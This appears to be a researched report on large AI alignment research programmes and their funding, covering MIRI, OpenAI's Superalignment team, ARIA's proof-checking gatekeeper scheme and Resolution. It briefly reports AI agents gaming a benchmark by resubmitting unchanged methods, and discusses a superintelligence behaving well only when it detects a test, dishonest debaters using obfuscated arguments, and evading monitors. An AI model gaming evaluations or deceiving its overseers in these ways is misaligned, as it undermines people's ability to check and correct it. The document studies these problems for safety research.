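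Logical induction impressed some specialists. *Betting on what is neither verifiable nor falsifiable* (2024) calls it the "crown jewel" of research on uncertainty about logic. Its contribution to AI safety was harder to judge. In 2016 Open Philanthropy had its advisers and eight academics review five of MIRI's recent results, although only the advisers saw logical induction, which was still unpublished. The advisers compared the total output to one to three years' work by an intelligent but unsupervised graduate student. They agreed that the research was especially unlikely to help if deep learning, the training of large neural networks, led to transformative AI within 20 years. Deep learning has since produced all the leading AI systems, so this objection is stronger now.

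Open Philanthropy still gave MIRI $500,000, partly because so few others had worked on the problem. The next year it awarded MIRI $3.75 million over three years. Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute General Support 2017* says this was largely because an outstanding machine-learning researcher had written a very positive review of logical induction. On balance, its advisers' views still left Open Philanthropy sceptical.

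### "Largely failed"

In 2017 MIRI shifted its main effort to new research that relied more on software. *2018 Update* (Soares, 2018) describes a search for a transparent alternative to gradient descent that would be easy to align from the start. Gradient descent trains neural networks through many small adjustments. MIRI kept the technical details private by default. Nate Soares, then its executive director, admitted that for the time being people had to judge the work mostly by abstract arguments, with few demonstrations to support them. He also wrote that nobody involved expected the research to die soon.

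Two years later he wrote in MIRI's *2020 Updates and Strategy* (2020) that the project had "largely failed", meaning that neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it as their main effort. He did not know whether they had carried it out badly, the subject was too hard, or the underlying theory was wrong. They also thought progress was too slow given how soon advanced AI might arrive.

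This looks like a scientific failure, in which researchers had adequate support but their idea did not work. MIRI spent more than $7.4 million in 2020, over four times its spending in 2015, and felt secure enough to skip its winter fundraiser. But it published so little of the research that outsiders cannot tell which of Soares's three explanations is right, and later researchers can learn little from the attempt. MIRI's older theoretical work continued on a smaller scale.

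In *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update*, MIRI's new chief executive, Malo Bourgon, announced that policy and communications would probably take priority over research. MIRI now thought it very unlikely that anyone would solve alignment in time to prevent human extinction. It had also found the public and policymakers more receptive to its warnings than expected, so it would seek an international agreement to halt progress towards smarter-than-human AI. The team working on the mathematical foundations left in June 2024 to continue independently (MIRI, 2024).

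MIRI has since roughly tripled its reserves through new donations, according to its *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (2026). In *MIRI's 2025 Fundraiser*, a discussion of that fundraiser, one employee called the work on foundations a "slam dunk" because its ideas had become basic to how AI researchers discuss agency. The employee also thought a large research push in 2020 and 2021 had been the right bet but had produced essentially nothing.

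### Orthogonal's plan

Orthogonal, a research group with views close to MIRI's, described a method of working backward from a full solution when it launched in 2023, which it called "backchaining". Researchers start with a story, however unlikely, of how the world avoids disaster from AI, then work out what would have to happen for it to come true. The group thought this would keep researchers from spending years on questions that turn out not to matter, such as what GPT-4 wants.

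Under Orthogonal's plan, researchers would first write a goal entirely in mathematics, chosen so that pursuing it would lead to a good world, and then design an AI that could pursue such a goal. The goal had to be mathematical because an AI might interpret ordinary words differently as it learned. The group thought the plan had less than an even chance of success, and perhaps less than one in ten.

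Nobody has yet produced either part. Researchers could learn from the plan what to look for, but not whether it existed. The National Cancer Institute's plan for a vaccine similarly depended on a human cancer virus that nobody had found.

### The Superalignment plan

OpenAI regarded alignment as a machine-learning problem that researchers could study on existing models. On 5 July 2023, OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* announced a team under Ilya Sutskever, the company's chief scientist, and Jan Leike, its head of alignment. The team aimed to solve the core technical challenges of aligning superintelligence within four years. OpenAI promised the effort 20% of the computing power the company had secured by the time of the announcement.

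The team wanted to build an automated alignment researcher, an AI about as good at the work as a person. OpenAI could then use huge amounts of computing power to multiply its efforts. The plan for making this first AI researcher trustworthy had three steps:

1. **Train it.** Other AI systems would help people judge work that they could not check unaided, which is called scalable oversight. The team would also study how a model's training carries over to tasks that nobody can check.
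2. **Validate it.** Automated tools would search for bad behaviour and for signs of trouble inside the model.
3. **Stress-test the methods.** The team would deliberately train misaligned models and see whether its tools caught them.

Soares and Fallenstein had argued in 2014 that nobody could safely delegate such work to a highly intelligent AI with reasons to deceive its programmers. The second and third steps were OpenAI's answer, but they help only if the tools catch a model that is trying to hide something. Some of the largest alignment grants of 2026 are similar bets on automated research.

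OpenAI also said what would count as success, which is rare in calls for a moonshot. A solution would have to include evidence and arguments that convinced the machine-learning and safety communities.

### The weak-to-strong experiment

The team's best-known experiment looked for a way to study the supervision of superintelligence before superintelligence exists. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, used a weak AI model in place of the human supervisor and a stronger model in place of the superintelligence:

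1. They trained a small model on correct answers to a task and had it label new examples. Some of its labels were wrong.
2. They trained a large model, the student, on those labels.
3. They trained another copy of the large model on correct answers, to see how well it could do.

They then calculated how much of the gap between the small and large models the student had recovered:

gap recovered = (student − supervisor) ÷ (large model trained on correct answers − supervisor)

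Suppose the supervisor scores 60%, the student 75% and the large model trained on correct answers 90%. The student has recovered 15 of the 30 points, or half the gap. A student that copied its supervisor exactly would score 60% and recover none of the gap.

| Task | Gap recovered with ordinary training | Improvements |
|---|---|---|
| 22 sets of language questions | About half, with a supervisor at GPT-2's level and GPT-4 as the student | Nearly 80% when training also rewarded the student for confidence in its own answers |
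| Chess puzzles | Near zero with the smallest supervisors, but sometimes over 40% when the models were closer in size | Better results from a chain of models, each training a slightly larger one |
| Predicting which chatbot answers people prefer | About 10% | No method came close to closing the gap |

Students almost always did better than their supervisors. Burns and colleagues think this is because a large model has learned a great deal from its earlier training, so the supervisor only needs to bring that knowledge out. The results were worst on the third task, which is the closest to how companies align chatbots. Companies train one model to predict people's preferences and use its predictions to train the chatbot. Burns and colleagues concluded that this method would probably work poorly for superhuman models without further research.

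They also gave two reasons why the real problem may be harder. The large models had learned from text written by people, so they had already seen human-level answers to these tasks, but nobody can supply superhuman text. And a superintelligence would probably be very good at predicting what people would say, which might make it easier for it to copy human mistakes than it was for GPT-4 to copy a small model's. The measure has a further weakness as a progress signal, because calculating it requires the correct answers, which nobody will have for work that people cannot check.

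Other researchers have continued this work. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) proves limits on how far the student's errors can fall, and attributes those limits mainly to the supervisor's quality and what the training rewards.

### The dispute over computing power

Sutskever and Leike left OpenAI in May 2024, and the company disbanded the team and gave its members, about 25 people, other work. Leike wrote that the team had sometimes been "struggling for compute" and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products".

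Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, cited six anonymous sources in reporting that the team never received anything close to 20% and that managers routinely turned down its requests for extra chips. According to one source, OpenAI never told the team how it would calculate the share. The promise could have meant 20% in each of the four years, 5% a year, or very little until the last year. Under the last reading, OpenAI could have given the team almost nothing in its first ten months without breaking the promise. Most of the sources said the shortage grew worse after November 2023, when Sutskever voted to dismiss the chief executive, Sam Altman, who soon returned. Another source said the team had been short of computing power from the beginning.

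OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's questions. Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, thanked Leike publicly and wrote that OpenAI needed to keep strengthening its safety work to match the stakes of each new model. Kahn took their statement to mean that OpenAI would do more testing of models in development and less theoretical work on future ones.

The Superalignment team's end was therefore an institutional failure, because OpenAI withdrew its support before anyone could find out whether the plan worked. The plan might have failed anyway, since the team's main experiment had shown that it still needed much better methods. OpenAI has continued to do alignment research. It later gave $7.5 million to The Alignment Project, a fund for independent research created by the UK AI Security Institute. OpenAI explained in *Advancing independent research AI alignment* that no organisation could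 make advanced AI safe on its own.

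## ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme

Safeguarded AI is a £59 million British research programme that set out to let powerful AI act only where a mathematical proof shows that it is safe enough. The government's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which follows DARPA's model, started it in 2024. The programme's first director, David Dalrymple, described a complete scheme and planned to fund the missing parts. No DARPA-style agency has come closer to starting with a full safety objective and funding the work needed to reach it. By May 2026, ARIA had cancelled one of the programme's three parts and redirected another to cybersecurity.

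### The gatekeeper design

*Safeguarded AI* (Dalrymple, 2024), the programme's founding thesis, begins with the limits of testing. A company can ask a model many questions and get no dangerous answers, but its users will ask other questions. Dalrymple wanted a guarantee that covered every plausible situation in which the AI might operate. Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI researcher, had already complained that nobody could give the kind of guarantee for advanced AI that they can for bridges and nuclear plants (The Next Web, 2024).

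The central part of the scheme was a gatekeeper, a system that lets an AI act only after checking a proof that it will stay within agreed limits. For an AI that balances supply and demand on an electricity grid, it would work roughly like this:

1. **Model the world.** Engineers and AI assistants write a mathematical model of everything that matters to the task, such as demand, weather, power lines and batteries. The model includes risks with known probabilities and also unknowns to which nobody can assign a probability. People audit it.
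2. **Specify safety.** The engineers state in mathematical terms what must not happen. For example, they might set a maximum probability that the AI injures someone who would have been unharmed if it had done nothing.
3. **Train a controller and look for a proof.** They turn an advanced AI model into a neural network that is easier to verify. Other AI models then search for a proof that this controller meets the specification in the world model.
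4. **Check the proof.** A simple program, which is itself formally verified, checks the proof. The gatekeeper admits the controller only if the proof is valid.
5. **Keep watching.** A monitor compares incoming data with the world model. If the system can no longer verify that the controller is safe, it switches to a backup that performs worse but has stronger guarantees.

Checking a proof is much easier than finding one, so nobody has to trust the AI that finds it. Suppose an AI discovers a formula that gives every state of the grid a danger score. The score is never negative, it is at least 1 in any blackout, and its expected value never rises from one moment to the next. If the score starts at 0.001, the probability of ever reaching a blackout is at most 0.1%, since a higher probability would push the expected score above 0.001. Finding such a formula may take an enormous search, but a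 checker only has to confirm that the score has these three properties.

The scheme would limit an AI's actions without changing its goals. Even an AI with harmful goals could do only what the proof allowed, as long as the world model and the specification were right.

### The end state and the three parts

Dalrymple ultimately wanted countries and companies to agree to use superhuman AI only inside systems with such guarantees, and eventually to use those systems to defend humanity against any AI that escaped control. He thought they would agree only if the research took less than 15 years and the guarded AI earned more than 5% of what unrestricted AI could. He judged that people at the time expected it to take 30 years and earn 3%. He hoped a successful programme would change those expectations to 13 years and 6%. In his simple game-theory model, that would be enough to make cooperation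 rational for each party, provided the others cooperated too. These numbers were assumptions.

The £59 million was for a first step, a demonstration in at least one narrow domain. Dalrymple divided the work into three parts, each meant to disprove a common objection.

| Part | What it would produce | Objection to disprove |
|---|---|---|
| Scaffolding, later called tooling | A language for world models and specifications, and software to check proofs | Nobody can formally specify what is safe in the real world |
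| Machine learning | AI that helps to write the models, finds proofs and trains verifiable controllers | AI that provably met a specification could not compete economically |
| Applications | A working system in an industry such as energy or medicine | Nobody would use it, because ordinary AI would be available |

For the first part of the programme, ARIA funded 22 projects in mathematical theory and offered £14.2 million for the software platform and its user interface, according to Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA* (2025). The second part, on machine learning, was to be a single award of £18 million, nearly a third of the programme's budget. Nine teams began work on the third part, on applications (University of Oxford, 2025, *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI*).

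### Can anyone model enough of the world?

The main objection to the design is that its guarantees hold only inside the model. If the modellers leave out a way that harm could occur, a valid proof does not rule out that harm. Engineers can probably list most of what matters on an electricity grid. An AI that answers any question from anyone is a much harder case, because the model would have to predict what people do with the answers, and the specification would have to define every kind of harm that might follow.

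ARIA's *Mathematics for Safe AI* argues that testing is not enough because advanced AI may exploit situations beyond human experience or comprehension. But the people who audit a world model may overlook those situations too.

Dalrymple agreed that people could not write such models by hand. He proposed building a very general mathematical language in which AI assistants would write the models, supervised by experts in each field. The modellers could leave an unknown open instead of guessing, and the monitor would detect if reality departed from the model. ARIA also stated, as a core belief, that people will eventually be able to build models that others can audit and that comprehensively capture the physical and social conditions for human flourishing.

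The first part of this answer is fairly convincing for narrow tasks. However, a proof has to hold for every possibility that the modellers leave open, and if there are too many, it may be impossible to prove that even a safe controller is safe. The monitor is useful only if it detects the problem in time for the backup to prevent harm. ARIA gave no date for comprehensive models of human flourishing.

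The planned demonstrations could not have settled the matter either. Dalrymple wanted early applications in which scientists already understood the phenomenon and small differences in starting conditions would not make it unpredictable. These criteria were sensible for a first attempt, but success on a power grid would have provided little evidence about AI in open-ended settings.

### ARIA stops the machine-learning award

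ARIA had paid for up to five teams to spend three and a half months writing full proposals for the £18 million award. In June 2025 it invited bids from a single organisation to lead the work, according to DevelopmentAid's *Safeguarded AI Programme* (2025). It stopped the selection that November, shortly before applications closed.

Dalrymple explained why in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025). Every leading model of the previous 12 months had been more capable than he expected, and measurements by the evaluation group METR showed the same trend. He now thought that many of the abilities the team was supposed to develop would soon "come online" by default, and that a dedicated team was therefore much less valuable. He told two colleagues that ARIA would more likely than not choose nobody. One of them, the agency's chief technology officer, asked whether they could stop,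 and the chief executive agreed. Dalrymple said it had not occurred to him that they could stop so late in the process.

He wanted to broaden the tooling instead, so that people could use it to verify software and hardware as well as to control physical systems. As a first demonstration, he suggested a formally verified firewall for infrastructure such as power grids and air traffic control. He also expected AI companies to train their models with ARIA's free tools. A model can cheat its way through a set of tests much more easily than it can fool a checker that requires a proof covering every case.

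The first results under this theory came from outside ARIA, and they showed that Dalrymple's forecast was right about software proofs. In October 2026, Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* reported that the company's AI, Claude, had proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries and found bugs that people had missed for years. Experts had taken years to verify the seL4 microkernel alone. Anthropic worked with Theorem, a company that is also involved in a small ARIA-funded project, but ARIA did not have to pay for the AI.

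### A new director and a new thesis

In early 2026 ARIA also dropped the second phase of the applications work, in which teams would have put guarded AI into physical systems. ARIA had wanted to demonstrate a much less risky way to release AI than a general chatbot service. According to its *Safeguarded AI*, this plan relied on the hypothesis that companies might not make high-risk AI openly available, and events had proved that hypothesis false. When such AI is openly available, a gatekeeper on the power grid does little to stop someone from attacking the grid with an unguarded model.

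Dalrymple then became an adviser, and Nora Ammann, who had helped him run the programme from the start, replaced him as director. His outlook had been changing. In an interview carried in Briefly's *'World may not have time' to prepare for AI safety risks*, he said that the science needed to make AI reliable was unlikely to arrive in time, given the economic pressure, and that the next best option was to limit the damage. However, *Ivan Vendrov's Shortform* describes him as far less worried than before about AI destroying humanity, because current models seem to him to have grasped what is good. ARIA did not give this as a reason for changing the programme.

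The revised thesis came out in May 2026. In *Safeguarded AI*, Ammann gives two reasons for the new direction. The first is that AI had advanced faster than expected, so ARIA had moved the £18 million to tooling. The second is that timely international agreement on a gatekeeper scheme had "become less likely", so the programme would concentrate on making society more resilient, starting with cybersecurity. ARIA had said in November 2025 that its belief in the programme's vision was unchanged, but by May it was no longer counting on the timely agreement that the vision depended on.

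Dalrymple had already hoped in 2024 that guarded AI would make civilisation harder for a rogue AI to attack. But he treated this resilience as one result of a scheme that would also restrict how people used the most powerful AI. Ammann's version puts no restrictions on advanced models and instead tries to protect the things they might attack.

The new plan also depends a little more on alignment research elsewhere. Ammann says that people will not need to trust AI agents blindly, but that how much useful work they can get from the agents depends on how aligned and reliable the agents are. One of her open questions is whether ARIA should assume that the leading models will remain reasonably steerable through 2030.

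### Where the programme stands

ARIA has committed £22 million to eight cybersecurity projects, whose targets range from software that contains AI agents to code that runs on millions of Android devices. It asked for teams that would build important software components, prove their main security properties with AI's help, and work in eight-week sprints. A separate team will attack what they build. ARIA announced the projects in autumn 2026, so they have no results yet.

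The earlier work has produced theory and preparation, but ARIA has not announced a working gatekeeper in any domain. By September 2026, ARIA's *Funded projects* listed at least seven of the 22 theory projects as closed. In the applications part, the start-up HASH interviewed more than 80 people who work in pharmaceutical supply chains and built mathematical models of those chains. It is now testing tools with industrial partners.

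The programme may also have lost a second director. ARIA's page still listed Ammann in that role in mid-October, but by late November its staff list included no director. The programme is due to end in December 2027.

### Good management or a lost objective?

Cancelling the machine-learning award looks like the right financial decision. A DARPA-style manager is supposed to stop paying for work that no longer makes sense, and ARIA did so before committing the £18 million. The National Cancer Institute, by contrast, kept renewing its virus contracts almost automatically. ARIA had spent some money on grants for writing proposals, and the cancellation annoyed some applicants.

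It is less clear that all the abilities ARIA wanted have arrived by default. The cancelled team was supposed to produce AI that could build world models from documents and measurements, reason consistently about them, prove that a controller was safe, and train controllers that were easy to verify. Anthropic's result is good evidence about proofs, but code is unusually easy to model because engineers have already defined what each instruction does. Nobody has written down the rules for how a city uses electricity, let alone how people respond to advice from an AI.

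The cybersecurity projects avoid this problem. Ammann presents them as a way to repeat what DARPA did in HACMS, but faster and on larger systems, which could be very valuable. *How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?* argues that better AI could remove many, though not all, of the practical barriers to verifying critical software. But all eight projects could succeed without anyone learning whether a gatekeeper can safely control an AI that acts in the wider world.

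ARIA probably spent its money better by changing course, but it gave up the complete objective. The original plan needed more than a decade, companies that kept dangerous models behind safeguards, and countries willing to cooperate. ARIA could not secure these by funding mathematics and software. Its decision was not a response to researchers building a gatekeeper and finding that it failed.

Some of the original design remains in the tooling work. The theorists are still working on specifications that compare an AI's actions with doing nothing, and on proofs about neural networks that control physical systems. Ammann wants to extend the applications to energy, transport and medical devices as the tools improve, and has raised the possibility of another call for projects in 2027. But Ammann expects others to build the most important applications after the programme ends.

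## Resolution and the large grants of 2026

ARIA began with one safety design and paid people to build its missing parts. The Alignment Project, a British-led fund, and Resolution, a new nonprofit, are two of the best-known alignment efforts of 2026. Both support many ideas at once because nobody knows which will work.

### The Alignment Project

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, launched the Alignment Project in July 2025 with a little over £15 million. More backers joined, and the total had reached £27 million by the time AISI published *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. The backers include ARIA, as well as Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft, which have their own models to align.

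The Alignment Project rests on the idea that no single discipline can solve alignment. It therefore invited people from other fields, including complexity theory, economics, cognitive science and cryptography, to work on particular parts of the problem. Each project typically gets between £50,000 and £1 million, according to OpenAI. More than 800 applications came in from 42 countries. AISI asked for 101 full proposals and funded 60 of them, including these three:

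- Dirk Bergemann of Yale, Stephen Morris of MIT and colleagues are using the economics of incentives to study how to control AI systems, and whether some systems should deliberately forget things.
- Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli of Stanford are testing a training method whose behaviour follows a known probability distribution. With the usual methods, it is hard to predict which of many possible solutions a network will settle on.
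- LawZero, a nonprofit founded by Yoshua Bengio, is building an AI in which one component proposes hypotheses and another checks them. LawZero trains the checker to have as little agency as possible, to reduce the risk of hidden goals.

This approach lets an economist contribute without first learning how to train a large model. But 60 separate teams may each solve their own part without anyone combining the results. Resolution's founders think a single large organisation would be better at combining them.

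### A $160 million start

Geoffrey Irving and Daniel Murfet founded Resolution, first called Sequent, with five colleagues in 2026. Irving was then AISI's chief scientist, and Murfet had left a tenured post in mathematics to work on alignment. The founders came from AISI's alignment team, which ran the Alignment Project, and from Timaeus, a group that uses a branch of mathematics called singular learning theory to study how neural networks learn. Resolution said in its launch post that it aimed to have 40 to 80 full-time staff within two years. It argued that if superintelligence is only a few years away, groups that share ideas every six months will have few chances to build on one another's work.

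The founders hoped to raise $100 million to $150 million at first. Coefficient Giving gave them $160 million, more than four times the size of the Alignment Project. Of this, $108 million is a base grant, and the other $52 million depends on how well hiring goes and how much computing power Resolution needs. Resolution reports that the grant took six weeks from first conversation to confirmation.

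Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* explains the size and speed of such grants. The funder committed $168 million to AI safety, security and the growth of the field in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and expects to pass $1 billion in 2026. It gives two main reasons:

- AI that transforms society may arrive within the next few years, so a lot of useful work is urgent.
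- Much more philanthropic money may be coming. Organisations need time to hire and plan, so a grant today is worth more than the same grant in two years.

Coefficient Giving has also recommended more than $70 million for Redwood Research, a technical safety laboratory, and $68 million for the research group Epoch AI. It approved $10 million for the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman 12 days after first talking to him. Tsimerman wants to draw top mathematicians into AI safety.

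The same funder was once much slower. In 2016, when it was called Open Philanthropy, it had academics help review MIRI's work before making a grant less than 1/300 the size of Resolution's. A typical grant now needs active approval from only one person besides the lead investigator. Moving faster makes sense if time is short, and Irving has a long record in the field. But the conditions on the last $52 million concern Resolution's growth, not its research, so meeting them would not show that it was any closer to aligning superintelligence.

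### More confidence before training

AI companies mostly study the models they have and fix the problems they find. Irving thinks this might work, but he doubts that good behaviour in current models is strong evidence about superintelligence. In an interview that Tom Reed recorded for 80,000 Hours in June 2026, Irving gave the example of Sparrow, a DeepMind chatbot he had worked on. Sparrow had learned to avoid racist remarks when it answered factual questions, but when the team then trained it to write poetry, it readily wrote racist poems.

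Irving recalls having the same argument around 2018 with Dario Amodei, now Anthropic's chief executive, who expected a model trained to behave well to keep behaving well as it grew. Years of successful experiments support the companies' view, and more capable models may be better at applying what they have learned to new situations. Irving accepts that the companies may be right, but he wants someone to prepare in case they are wrong.

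Resolution therefore looks for principled reasons to trust a superintelligence before anyone trains it. The launch post lists five areas of interest, and Irving has since added philosophy.

| Area | What researchers would study |
|---|---|
| Learning theory | How training shapes what a network learns |
| Scalable oversight | How AI can help people supervise work they cannot check |
| Heuristic arguments | What a model knows, and how likely it is to do something very rare |
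| Game theory | How incentives affect AI systems, including the kind of foundations MIRI worked on |
| Personas | Why a model's character traits tend to change together |

The last area grew out of the finding that a model trained to write insecure code also began to praise dictators. If theorists understood such links, they might be able to preserve good traits as models become more capable. Resolution expects the areas to help one another. For example, learning theory might show when in training to intervene, and scalable oversight might show which behaviour to encourage.

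Resolution counts finding obstacles as a result. A proof that a popular training method must eventually fail would show companies that they should drop it, and might persuade governments to slow AI development, which Irving thinks should already have happened. He points out that complexity theorists celebrate the known obstacles to settling whether P equals NP, the most famous open problem in their field. Gödel's theorems were a similar result for Hilbert's program. Resolution stayed outside the AI companies partly because "we might need to yell" if it found only obstacles.

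Resolution falls somewhere between complete-solution research and incremental work. It is concerned with superintelligence, not just the faults of current chatbots, but it says it is not aiming at a complete understanding of deep learning. It has no list of everything a solution would require, and hopes that success in a few areas, or even one, will be enough. Another nonprofit, the Institute for Responsible Superintelligence (RESI), is closer to complete-solution research because it wants to specify safety properties in advance and design systems that provably have them.

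### What an asymptotic guarantee promises

One of Resolution's goals is to prove asymptotic guarantees, which show that the chance of unsafe behaviour falls to a tolerable level once some quantity, such as the amount of training data, is large enough.

As a simplified example, suppose a company has 1,000 programs that could run a machine, and at least one is perfectly safe. The company tests every program in n random trials and discards any that does something dangerous. A program that is dangerous in at least 1% of situations has at most a 99% chance of passing each trial, so its chance of passing all n is at most 0.99ⁿ. The chance that at least one such program survives is at most 1,000 × 0.99ⁿ.

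| Trials per program | Highest possible chance that a dangerous program survives |
|---|---|
| 500 | No useful limit, since the formula gives more than 100% |
| 1,000 | 4.3% |
| 2,000 | 0.0002% |

The company does not need to understand how the programs work. But the proof assumes that the trials resemble real use and that the company can recognise danger. A superintelligence might violate the first assumption by behaving well only when it detects a trial, and the second by causing harm that nobody notices. Many asymptotic guarantees are weaker than this one, because they show only that the risk eventually becomes tolerable, not how much data that takes. MIRI's logical induction had the same weakness.

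Mathematicians have proved guarantees of this kind for some algorithms that learn from rewards, but not for neural networks. Resolution wants to prove them under simplifying assumptions about training, and then bring the real training of neural networks as close to those assumptions as possible. The theorems would not strictly apply to the resulting models, so the confidence they provided would depend on how closely the real training matched the assumptions.

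### Obfuscated arguments

Resolution would like a guarantee for debate, a form of scalable oversight in which two AI systems argue opposite sides of a question and a person picks the winner. The person may be unable to answer the question alone, but the hope is that the honest debater will win because it can point to the false step in a dishonest argument.

Beth Barnes tested this at OpenAI with human debaters, who argued about physics problems in front of a judge who did not know the answers. According to Irving, Barnes fixed several flaws in the method but got stuck on one. A dishonest debater could win with a long, complicated argument that sounded right but contained a mistake neither debater could locate. The honest debater could only say that something seemed wrong, and the dishonest one would reply that anyone who knew of a real mistake could point it out.

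Researchers call this the problem of obfuscated arguments. For instance, an AI might give a 1,000-step argument, with one false step, that a chemical plant is safe. An inspector who checks ten steps at random has a 1% chance of finding the error. The inspector cannot reject all long arguments, because a correct one would look much the same. Irving thinks there is a good chance that every form of scalable oversight will run into this problem as AI becomes superintelligent, and he knows of no good solution.

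### Is theory easier to automate?

Like OpenAI's Superalignment team, Resolution wants AI to do much of the research. It thinks theory will make this easier, because a proof is either valid or not. An AI can therefore try many proofs and keep the ones that pass a check. Experiments are harder to interpret, but combining them with proofs gives researchers two ways to catch false progress. Irving imagines people choosing the definitions while AI suggests conjectures, proves or refutes them, and runs numerical experiments.

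AI has since become even better at finding proofs, as the proof of the Riemann hypothesis showed. But nobody has stated the alignment problem as precisely as that hypothesis. Resolution itself suggests that choosing good definitions may be the hardest part of mathematics. An AI could correctly prove a theorem about a simple model of training, but the theorem would be of little use if the model left out what makes real training dangerous.

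*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) examines this kind of problem in detail. It argues that even if the AIs doing alignment research are not plotting against anyone, their work could still convince people that a dangerous system is safe. Irving and Jacob Pfau, another founder of Resolution, are two of the paper's four authors, so the organisation knew of these objections from the start.

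The argument depends on a distinction between crisp tasks, such as proving a theorem, and fuzzy tasks, such as deciding what an experiment implies about a more advanced model. Human judgement is systematically wrong on some fuzzy tasks. If people train an AI by rewarding answers they approve of, the mistakes that remain will tend to be the ones people miss. An AI may also make mistakes that no person would think to look for. For example, an AI testing another model might name a file "scheming_test.py" and so reveal the test to that model.

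Combining results is another fuzzy task. Bowkis and colleagues imagine an AI that writes ten papers, each with evidence that the next model is safe. Suppose, for illustration, that each paper has a 20% chance of being wrong, and that the model is safe if at least one is right. If the errors are independent, the chance that all ten are wrong is about one in 10 million. But if all ten rely on the same doubtful assumption, that chance could be as high as 20%. Papers by copies of one AI are especially likely to share such assumptions.

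In most sciences, later work exposes mistakes like these. Irving expects the same of research on making AI more capable, because an error there produces a weak model, which people eventually notice. But an error in alignment could produce a superintelligence that takes control before anyone can correct it.

Theory removes part of this problem because a proof checker can catch an invalid step, however persuasive it sounds. But people still have to judge whether the assumptions fit real AI systems. Resolution accepts this and says it is not confident that automation will work in time.

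### Early evidence on automated research

The best results so far are on well-defined tasks. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 try to correct ten faults in small language models, including deception and flattery. The agents invented training methods, tested them on public benchmarks and refined them for up to 48 hours. For each fault, the best method also improved the model's score on a benchmark the agents had not seen.

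Chen and colleagues also asked 28 experienced researchers for ideas on seven of the faults, and the agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven. The comparison favours the agents, because the researchers could not revise their ideas after seeing results, while the agents' score was the best of roughly 150 attempts. The agents cheated in 2.4% of 1,601 runs, for example by resubmitting an unchanged method in the hope of a luckier score. Chen and colleagues deliberately chose faults that benchmarks can measure, so the study does not show that AI can do the fuzzy tasks that worry Bowkis and colleagues.

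OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) covers a wider range of work. In October 2026 the company's agents completed, without help, an estimated 46% of their assigned research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. Success varied a lot by type of task. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that the agents failed 75% of the time at writing code to run finished models, and that OpenAI still considers people central to AI development.

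This is good news for Resolution's everyday work, much of which will be coding and running experiments. But the figures do not show whether agents can choose a good research question or tell when a set of results shares a hidden flaw. The same progress could also speed up AI development, as The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) points out, leaving less time for alignment. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues write in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) that this progress is also becoming harder to measure.

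### People and time

In *Import AI 461*, Jack Clark welcomed Resolution's launch, although he co-founded Anthropic, one of the companies whose approach Resolution criticises. He thought such organisations improved the chances of finding better alignment methods and could raise the alarm if a company did something dangerous.

Resolution worries that it may harm other groups by hiring the experienced researchers they need. It does not plan to take on people who still need a lot of training, so it will do little to relieve the shortage of experienced researchers.

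Resolution expects to take two years to reach full size, and Irving thinks superintelligence will most likely arrive in two to three. Few people have looked for the missing definitions, so he hopes that some are simple enough for good theorists to find within six months or a year.

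## Whether byproducts justify programmes that miss their goal

A funder who doubts that anyone will fully solve alignment may still pay people to try, because the attempt could produce other useful results. Some failed programmes did. The virus programme at the National Cancer Institute never delivered its vaccine, but it helped biologists discover oncogenes, and Hilbert's program led to computability theory and, much later, proof checkers. Useful byproducts are not enough to justify a programme, though, because the same money could have funded something else, and defenders of ambitious research often leave out that comparison.

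### The comparison a funder has to make

A funder with a fixed sum should choose the ambitious programme over more modest work if

pS + B > D

Here p is the chance that the programme succeeds, S is the value of success, B is the expected value of the byproducts, and D is the expected value of spending the same money directly on useful parts of the problem.

Suppose that success is worth 1,000 units, the byproducts are worth 15 and direct spending is 30. The programme breaks even if its chance of success is (30 − 15) ÷ 1,000, or 1.5%. Without byproducts, it would need a 3% chance. The byproducts halve the chance of success that the funder needs, but they would justify the programme on their own only if they were worth more than the direct spending.

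| Change to the example | Break-even chance of success |
|---|---|
| None | 1.5% |
| Byproducts are worth 5 | 2.5% |
| Byproducts are worth 35 | None needed |
| Success is worth 100 | 15% |
| Direct spending also has a 1% chance of solving the whole problem | 2.5% |

People who work on one part of a problem sometimes solve all of it. A 1% chance of that adds 10 units to D, as the last row shows.

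Nobody can estimate the odds of solving alignment well enough to tell 1% from 3%. And if a funder values success highly enough, even a tiny chance of it will justify almost any programme. B and D therefore deserve close attention, because there is at least some evidence about them.

### What wartime research and Apollo left behind

*America, Jump-Started* (Gross and Sampat, 2023) measures some of the byproducts of American research funding during the Second World War. It uses data on all the inventions that the Office of Scientific Research and Development (OSRD) funded, and finds that this spending helped create technology clusters across the country, along with more high-tech businesses and jobs. The effects lasted until at least the 1970s, long after OSRD had closed, apparently because inventors and companies benefit from being near one another, so places with an early lead kept attracting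 more of them.

The results for Apollo were much weaker. Kantor and Whalley (2025), in *Moonshot*, studied whether NASA's contracts made American manufacturing grow. They could not simply compare places that won contracts with places that didn't, because NASA looked for companies with promising technology, which might have grown anyway. They got around this with declassified CIA reports on the Soviet space programme:

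1. They used the reports to identify the technologies that spaceflight required. Soviet engineers had no reason to favour technologies that American companies happened to be good at, so this list did not depend on NASA's choices.
2. They searched American patents from before 1958 for similar technical terms. This showed which industries in which counties had a head start before the space race.
3. They compared how those industries and others grew before, during and after the space race.

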